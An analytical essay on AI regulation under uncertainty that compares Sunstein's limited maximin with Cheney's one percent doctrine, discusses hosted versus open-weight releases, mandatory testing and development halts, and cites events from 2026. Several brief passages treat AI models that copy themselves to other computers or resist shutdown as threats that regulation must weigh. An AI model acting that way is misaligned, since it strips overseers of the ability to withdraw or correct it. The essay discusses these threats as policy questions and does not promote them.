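Suppose a system brings a gain of 1 a year for two years if it is harmless and a loss of 3 a year if it is harmful. A year of full use reveals which it is. If people can abandon a harmful system after the first year, the expected value of adopting it is 2(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, where *p* is the chance of harm, and this is positive when *p* is below 40%. If they can't abandon it, the loss lasts for two years, and the expected value is positive only when *p* is below 25%.

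When adoption is irreversible, it may be best to start with only some users. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to how widely people use the system. With the figures above and a 20% chance of harm, the best plan is to adopt the system for two-thirds of its possible uses in the first year, then for the rest if no harm appears.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman instead assume that society learns over time and find that gradual adoption is best. The two results differ mainly because of their assumptions about learning. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an Economic Policy article summarising Gans's work, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during the pause, except for people who are already very worried.

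The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm may know more than the regulator about a technology that nobody can scale back, and may care too little about the harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the firm can expand and revising the cap as evidence arrives. Like maximin, this adaptive speed limit protects against the worst case, but here the worst case concerns what the firm knows and wants. The regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, so the proof does not cover Knightian uncertainty about the danger itself.

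Learning from problems as people use AI is a reasonable approach to fraud, misinformation and lost jobs, because society can survive these harms and learn from them. It is useless if the first clear evidence of a danger is the catastrophe itself. The break-in at Hugging Face falls between these cases, because people learned a great deal about AI agents from it and the damage was limited.

### Open weights and hosted models

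A developer can host a model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, or publish the model's weights for anyone to download. A developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, but publication is irreversible once others have downloaded them. Deleting the original file doesn't remove those copies, and the developer can't make their owners install a new safeguard.

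Access to a hosted AI model can be withdrawn after release, as happened in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

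The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but objected that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Officials lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

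In 19 days, Anthropic had withdrawn, modified and restored a product with hundreds of millions of users. If it had published the weights, the government's order would have achieved very little. Whether or not the withdrawal was justified, hosting reduced the harm from a mistake in either direction. The government could stop people from using the models if they were dangerous, and customers lost less than three weeks of access if they were safe.

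Hosting a model lets its developer withdraw it only while no one else has a copy. *Radical Optionality* points out that a developer with secure weights can postpone a release until it has better safeguards, but that postponing achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the weights. A model that copied itself to other computers would be equally hard to withdraw.

People may also come to depend on a hosted model. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members can do a task themselves or use AI. Their skills improve with practice and fade when they rely on AI, and they tend to copy their more successful peers. A temporary fall in the price of AI can leave them dependent on it even after the price goes back up. The company could still switch the model off, but users could not easily go back to doing the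 task themselves. This is a mathematical result, so it does not establish how common such dependence is among real workers.

Some people may want a release to be irreversible. Sunstein notes that giving up flexibility can be valuable, as it was for Ulysses, who made his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. He calls this precommitment value. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the power to cut users off, and so protects them from an order like the one in June. That protection is most valuable when the model is useful and unlikely to cause great harm. For the most capable models, the option argument favours hosting first and publishing after testing. It doesn't support a permanent ban on open models, because there is no reason to keep delaying publication once the testers have nothing more to learn.

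### Permanent losses on both sides

Sunstein warns that precautions can be irreversible too, so regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Precautions can involve sunk costs, which is spending that nobody can recover. For example, a power company that buys equipment to reduce its emissions can't get all its money back if climate change turns out to be mild.

Sunstein's two principles can therefore give opposite advice. The anti-catastrophe principle may favour spending heavily at once, while concern about sunk costs favours waiting to see whether the spending is needed. Some writers on climate change conclude that uncertainty is a reason to invest less now. Sunstein disagrees, because he thinks the permanent losses from warming are large enough to justify the permanent losses from preventing it. He reaches this conclusion by comparing the size and likelihood of the losses,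 not from the principle alone.

The conflict is less severe for precautions that require little unrecoverable investment. For example, a government could build an expensive laboratory to test one kind of AI, or it could require developers to wait 60 days before using a new model in research. If developers changed their methods, the laboratory might become worthless, but the government could drop the waiting period for future models.

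American courts have faced the same difficulty. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, so they tended to halt a project when an agency had not properly studied its effects. They made an exception when halting the project would itself cause irreparable damage. For example, an order closing a logging road might stop workers from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on each side, though it added that environmental injury is often permanent.

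Delaying AI also causes permanent losses. The death of a patient whom a delayed treatment would have saved is as final as extinction. Each person is also unique, so both losses are irreversible in both of Sunstein's senses. A regulator therefore can't choose between them just by asking which is irreversible.

Extinction and delay also differ in option value. If a delay proves to be a mistake, the survivors can end it and learn from it, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn. This is a reason to regard extinction as worse than the same number of deaths spread over time. But the value of keeping a choice open is limited, so it does not justify regarding extinction as infinitely bad, as the ruin argument does.

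### Rules that outlast their reasons

A government can repeal a rule, but it may not do so when the reason for the rule disappears. *Radical Optionality* gives the example of California's SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Legislators passed the bill in the summer of 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model whose base model apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. If the governor had signed the bill, legislators would have needed a new law to change the threshold.

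Psychology also makes decisions harder to reverse. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, observed in an environmental case that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once it is built. He therefore thought courts should consider halting a project before it gained momentum. His reasoning applies equally to a data centre and to a regulatory agency that has hired its staff.

A decision not to regulate can be just as durable. In 2025 Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. *Radical Optionality* (Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock) points out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. Congress would probably not have reversed the ban or passed federal rules to replace the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

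### Building the capacity to act

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI without imposing strict rules yet. They argue that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some public oversight, and that a government takes years to hire experts and set up secure ways of testing models. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it may act too late or regulate badly in a hurry. Preparing early gives it the ability to regulate without committing it to do so.

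They recommend that governments:

- require developers to report test results and security measures, and let auditors check them;
- protect employees who disclose serious dangers, even if no law has been broken;
- expand public testing of advanced models;
- set security standards that make weights harder to steal;
- hire more AI experts than they need at present, perhaps with a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.

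These measures would cost taxpayers money, but Winter and Bullock think they would barely slow innovation. The two would accept almost any realistic price, arguing that even a 5% chance of making the transition to advanced AI go better would justify the cost many times over. But the same reasoning would support almost any measure that might help, so a government with a limited budget can't use it to decide what to fund first.

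A more serious objection is that the capacity to intervene may be hard to undo. Officials who have it may look for reasons to use it, and a later government could turn it against its opponents. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that testing models or protecting whistleblowers gives officials little power to abuse. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this danger.

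The June withdrawal came less than two months after the essay appeared, and it gives some support to both sides. A government with more experts and a clear procedure might have examined the reported flaw before cutting off foreign users. But the government used export controls for this purpose without any new law, which suggests that officials will stretch the powers they have.

Some kinds of capacity are easy to undo. The Biden administration proposed that companies building the most advanced models report regularly on safety tests and security. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Powers that Congress writes into law are probably more durable, because Congress would have to pass another law to remove them.

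The least dangerous kind of capacity may therefore be the easiest to lose. A government could correct this by writing the reporting duties into law and setting an expiry date for any power to halt development, although that power might then expire shortly before someone needed it.

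## Whether limited maximin escapes the objections to the one percent doctrine

A government that can halt AI development must decide how much evidence of danger would justify doing so. Cheney thought that a 1% chance of catastrophe was enough to act as if the catastrophe were certain. Sunstein rejects Cheney's rule, but limited maximin could also seem reckless, because it allows a regulator to act without knowing whether the chance is even 1%.

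Since at least 2002, Sunstein has opposed strong precaution while supporting some protection against catastrophe. He attacked the strong precautionary principle in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, but accepted that governments may sensibly spend heavily to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, giving terrorism as an example. According to City Journal, *Worst-Case Scenarios* rejects the one percent doctrine but allows action against a worst case whose probability nobody can know, as long as officials remember that their action could create something worse. These positions are consistent, but it is less clear that officials applying limited maximin would behave differently from officials applying the one percent doctrine.

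### The two rules side by side

| | One percent doctrine | Limited maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | At least 1% | Unknown |
| Cost of the response | Ignored | Must not be extremely high |
| Worst cases considered | Only the feared catastrophe | The worst case under each option |
| Response | Act as if the catastrophe were certain | Choose the option with the least bad worst case, if the conditions hold |

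As stated, the rules differ on every point, and they lead to different decisions in the invented case of the AI regulator. Suppose the system can only be benign or catastrophic, and the chance of catastrophe is 1%. An official who follows Cheney treats the catastrophe as certain, compares losses of 1,000 from permission, 150 from testing and 50 from a ban, and bans the system. Plain maximin also leads to a ban. Under Sunstein's conditions the regulator would only require testing, which has an expected value of 87.6, compared with 89 for permission and −10.4 for a ban. Cheney's doctrine is therefore closer to plain maximin than to the limited version.

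Officials who follow the doctrine also have little reason to check whether a threat is real. Jeremy Waldron gives an example in the London Review of Books. American officials suspected that al-Qaida was hiding the coordinates of its targets inside digital photographs. The suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded, but soldiers flooded New York's Grand Central Station at various times in 2003. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic would have made officials ask what evidence they had that the photographs contained coordinates.

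In a letter about Waldron's review, a reader named Gordon Ross suggested that Cheney's rule was a "Zero Per Cent Doctrine", since its followers needed no evidence. The name could also describe limited maximin, because an unknown probability may be far below 1% and the rule sets no minimum. Only the credibility requirement and the condition about losses limit when it applies.

### When the chance is 1% to 5%

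In his 2024 essay, Sunstein imagines regulators who know that the chance of some catastrophe is above 1% but below 5%. Regulators who believed this about AI would be in Cheney's position, with a small but real chance of an intolerable loss, and could not claim to face Knightian uncertainty. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein had already suggested that officials might put the chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack, Cheney's own subject, above zero but below 5%.

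Here regulators have to weigh expected values instead of applying limited maximin, and this leads to a very different response from Cheney's. In the invented case, at a 5% chance of catastrophe, testing has an expected value of 78, compared with 45 for permission and −12 for the ban. At 1%, permission has a slightly higher expected value than testing. The ban has the lowest expected value at both ends of this range.

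However, weighing does not guarantee a moderate answer. If human extinction is valued as a loss of $600 trillion, Posner's minimum, then removing a 1% chance of it is worth $6 trillion and removing a 5% chance is worth $30 trillion. A regulator could use sums this large to justify almost any precaution, unless they also counted the benefits the precaution gave up and the dangers it created. An official who put a value on extinction but not on lost medical progress would reach the same conclusion as Cheney.

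The change of method is also awkward, because a regulator who learns that an unknown chance is at most 5% must switch rules, and the two rules could disagree. In the invented choice between permission and testing, they disagree only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1.2%. This range is narrow because Sunstein's conditions require a precaution to avoid a large loss at a small sacrifice. A precaution that required a larger sacrifice would have a higher break-even probability, so the change of method would matter more, but the precautions that require the largest sacrifices fail his conditions.

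### Calling a probability unknowable

Students in Sunstein's experiments on probability neglect were given the odds but made too little use of them. An official could also neglect the odds, with more apparent justification, by claiming that nobody knows them. Someone who wants a precaution that the evidence doesn't support has a motive to make this claim, because maximin can then be used to justify the precaution. Opponents of regulation have a similar motive, because they can then demand a reliable probability before the government acts.

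Public statements about AI make it easy to claim that the probability of doom is unknown. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20% but says that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, also calls any guess a wild one, yet thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton and LeCun both give some indication of how likely they think doom is, even though they say they don't know the probability.

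Part of the confusion comes from how researchers use numbers. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside hear it as they would a one in ten chance of an aircraft crashing. A regulator who treats the figure as a measured risk overstates what is known, but ignoring it would mean dismissing a considered opinion that the danger is not negligible.

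Regulators can answer the charge of probability neglect by making their claim of ignorance open to challenge. Before using maximin, they could publish the proposed measure's break-even probability, set out the evidence, and explain why it doesn't show whether the true probability is above or below that figure. To require testing in the invented case, an official would have to explain why nobody can show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1.2%. The official could not have used maximin against particle accelerators, because the evidence from cosmic rays makes a disaster far too unlikely. A determined official could still read the evidence selectively, but critics would know which claim to dispute.

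Under this procedure, maximin still neglects probability, because it gives no credit to a safeguard that only makes catastrophe less likely. People who are sure that disaster is coming can make a similar mistake. Someone who accepts Yampolskiy's figure of nearly 100% may think it pointless to reduce the chance to 90%, although doing so would save about as many lives on average as reducing it from 20% to 10%.

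### Cascades of alarm and reassurance

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Axios described what followed as an online panic.

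The episode looks like an availability cascade in some ways. Few of the people who saw Coxon's post could have judged the evidence themselves, and each repetition made the danger seem more widely accepted. Some people suspected deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But the researchers' beliefs predated the panic. Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had given similar estimates before, and the panic mainly brought them to more people.

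A cascade among researchers would be more troubling, because regulators rely on experts to tell them which threats are credible. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a count of worried experts is a poor substitute for evidence, since the experts share the same cognitive biases. Experts who have read the same arguments and work at the same few companies do not form their views independently. Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to agree in public, but participants in a Delphi survey also read each other's reasons, so they can still pass on a mistake. The same objection applies to sceptics who agree with one another, and agreement in either group can come from shared evidence as easily as from shared bias.

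The theory of cascades appeals to people who are optimistic about AI. In his post *Availability Cascades*, one of these optimists, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, calls it the most important idea he has encountered in the last 20 years. The post does not mention AI, but an optimist could use the theory to explain why so many people fear AI without asking whether the fear is justified.

Andreessen writes that nobody can judge how important a topic is from the presence, size or absence of a cascade, so optimists who call the fear of AI a cascade are giving no evidence that AI is safe. He also describes startup founders as availability entrepreneurs, who succeed by setting off cascades about their companies and products. If he is right, enthusiasm for AI can spread on as little evidence as fear of it.

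Reassurance can spread in the same way. Keynes thought that people who know very little about the future tend to assume it will be like the past and to copy what most others think. Sunstein applies this to AI in his 2024 essay, where he suggests that people may conclude AI won't cause horrific harm because earlier inventions didn't. Even a sound reassurance can change as people repeat it. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Anyone who repeats the judgement without "today's" extends it to future systems, which the report did not do.

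People also tend to underrate dangers they have never seen. According to City Journal, Sunstein observed that Americans would have rejected anything like the Patriot Act before 11 September 2001, although Islamist terrorism was already a real threat. Climate change had produced no comparable event, so it worried them less. There can be no vivid example of human extinction before it happens. In the chapter that introduces the anti-catastrophe principle, Sunstein discusses how governments should deal with too little public fear as well as too much.

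The remedy for limited maximin is to judge credibility by the evidence for a mechanism, not by the number of believers. Farber's test on Legal Planet does this by requiring credible scientific evidence and excluding "pure conjecture". The break-in at Hugging Face would be evidence about AI agents even if nobody had heard of it, whereas 110 million views do not strengthen Coxon's argument. Some testimony does count, such as Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, because he is in a position to know.

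A cascade can still influence the evidence indirectly, because researchers and their funders look harder for dangers that people are talking about. Better tests of credibility would not correct this, but a government could partly do so by funding studies of dangers that get less attention and by publishing results that make a feared disaster look less likely.

### "So be it"

Sunstein's relaxed attitude to excess precaution in 2024 is hard to reconcile with his earlier insistence on counting its costs. The tension is greatest with his 2006 article, in which he wanted governments to impose very large costs only if the probability of catastrophe was demonstrable. An agency facing Knightian uncertainty can't demonstrate a probability, so under that standard it could never impose such costs.

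These statements fit together if the required evidence rises with the cost. A regulator who can't state the probability may take precautions with modest or even considerable costs, but needs evidence of probability before imposing very large ones. The 2024 condition against extremely significant losses sets roughly the same limit, and "so be it" then applies only to excess below that limit. Sunstein never sets out this scale, and his phrase "strong protective measures" could describe some very expensive policies.

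He remarks that strong measures help people sleep better. Peace of mind is a real benefit that a government may count, but if the fear came from a cascade, better information might relieve it much more cheaply. Sunstein criticised the response to Love Canal on these grounds. Before counting public relief as a reason for precaution, a regulator would have to check that the danger itself passes the credibility test.

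### Nuclear power and modified crops

Nuclear power and genetically modified crops show the harm that excess precaution can do, and Sunstein's opponents have used both against him. In a review of *Laws of Fear* for the Catholic magazine *America*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2005) argued that if the risks of nuclear power are catastrophic, Sunstein contradicts himself by supporting both nuclear power and the anti-catastrophe principle. If the risks are tiny, she asked, why does the industry need the Price-Anderson Act, which shields it from more than 98% of the damages that citizens could claim?

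She cited American government studies that put the probability of a core melt in the United States at 20% and the possible deaths at 150,000, with contamination over an area the size of Pennsylvania. These figures weaken her charge of contradiction, because Sunstein meant his principle for catastrophes without assignable probabilities. If every melt killed 150,000 people, a 20% chance of one would mean 30,000 expected deaths. The true figure would be lower, since most melts would be less severe than the worst case, but an agency could estimate it and compare it with the harm from other sources of energy. The liability limit is also weaker evidence than she suggests, because a company may need protection from an enormous claim even when the accident behind it is very unlikely.

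The charge does expose a gap in the 2005 principle. Giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and Sunstein thought that global warming also had catastrophic worst cases of unknown probability. A regulator would face a possible catastrophe on each side and could not use the principle to choose which to guard against. The 2024 conditions are an improvement because the regulator has to compare both worst cases and both sets of gains. If the two worst cases are similar, limited maximin does not settle the choice, and the regulator has to decide on other grounds.

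On modified crops, Shrader-Frechette and Sunstein disagreed mostly about the benefits. Sunstein had called Zambia's refusal of modified corn in 2002 absurd, because it risked starvation. Shrader-Frechette replied that none of the modified seeds then on sale increased yield, nutrition or drought resistance, and that 80% of them were engineered to survive herbicides. Her reply is directly relevant to what farmers would lose from a ban, but it doesn't answer the Zambian case, where the corn was food aid and the benefit was having something to eat. Gardiner could treat the crops as a good case for maximin only by assuming that the gains mattered little.

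Sunstein's 2024 admission that both examples look badly out of date therefore damages his own rule. Elster and Gardiner seem to have misjudged what people would give up, and judging this correctly is supposed to keep the limited rule from becoming extreme. A regulator who underestimates the benefits of AI would repeat the mistake. Hindsight is an imperfect guide, since early worries about a technology may have been reasonable even if it turned out well, and people remember false alarms partly because nothing happened.

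The Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, is a precedent for successful precaution. According to City Journal, Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* attributes the treaty's success to evidence that its benefits far exceeded its costs, because industry already had the technology to comply. Americans did not believe that the Kyoto Protocol's benefits far exceeded its costs. The comparison favours precautions that restrict something with a workable substitute, such as an untested AI model that a tested one could replace.

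### An indefinite halt

Suppose a government proposes to stop all development of more capable AI indefinitely. An official who follows Cheney's doctrine asks only whether the chance of catastrophe is at least 1%. If it is, as Hubinger and Hinton believe, the government must act as if catastrophe were certain and halt development, without considering the patients who would miss new treatments.

But there is probably also at least a 1% chance that a halt would let a less careful rival build a catastrophic system first, so Cheney's doctrine would require the official to oppose the halt too. The doctrine gives a clear answer only if the official considers just one of these risks.

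The halt resembles the approach to Iraq in another way if it lasts until developers prove their systems are safe. After 2001 the American government adopted a strategy that in effect required "rogue" states to show they had no weapons of mass destruction. It can be impossible to prove that a danger does not exist. Developers have less cause to complain than a country facing invasion, because they create the risk and hold most of the evidence about it. Even so, a demand for complete proof may amount to a permanent ban.

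Under limited maximin, the regulator first compares the worst cases. If only one country halts AI development, the worst case may hardly change, because a rival could still cause it. A halt could also leave a few people in control of existing systems. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, warns against measures that reduce competition or reserve advanced AI for a few, and prefers narrow rules for "specific measurable risks". Sunstein could not fully accept this preference, since his rule exists for risks that nobody can measure, but the warning about concentrated power still belongs in the comparison of worst cases.

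A worldwide halt that governments could enforce might pass that first comparison, but without an end date it would fail the condition about losses. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could still defend the halt by weighing that likelihood against the losses. Sunstein's 2006 standard would require them to demonstrate the likelihood, and an expert's self-described wild guess does not do so. Evidence that AI agents could repeatedly defeat every attempt to shut them down would be much stronger.

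Some warnings support a narrower measure. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", as Axios reports. A regulator who believes this has a reason to forbid superintelligence until alignment improves, but not to stop every improvement in medical or programming tools, or to keep the prohibition after the problem is solved.

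### Mandatory testing

If the government instead required developers to test powerful models before release, Cheney's follower would think this better than nothing but would still prefer a ban. Limited maximin supports testing because, in the invented case, it greatly reduces the worst loss and gives up little.

That support depends on what the invented loss of 150 after testing means. If it is the actual damage from a catastrophe after testers have found the worst faults and developers have fixed them, testing improves the worst case, and the regulator can rely on limited maximin. But if the test catches 85% of catastrophic systems and misses the rest, 150 is only the average loss (15% of 1,000). A system that passes by mistake still causes the full loss, so limited maximin gives no reason to require the test.

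The expected values are the same under both interpretations, but the second requires the regulator to defend the claim that the chance of catastrophe is above about 1.2%.

A regulator could bring the second case closer to the first by limiting the damage a model can do after it passes. Developers could release a new model to a small number of users, keep it on their own servers and withdraw it at the first sign of serious harm. This might stop a series of cyberattacks before the losses became enormous. It offers much less protection against a model that can copy itself elsewhere or resist being switched off. For such a model, the case for testing still depends on a judgement that catastrophe is likely enough.
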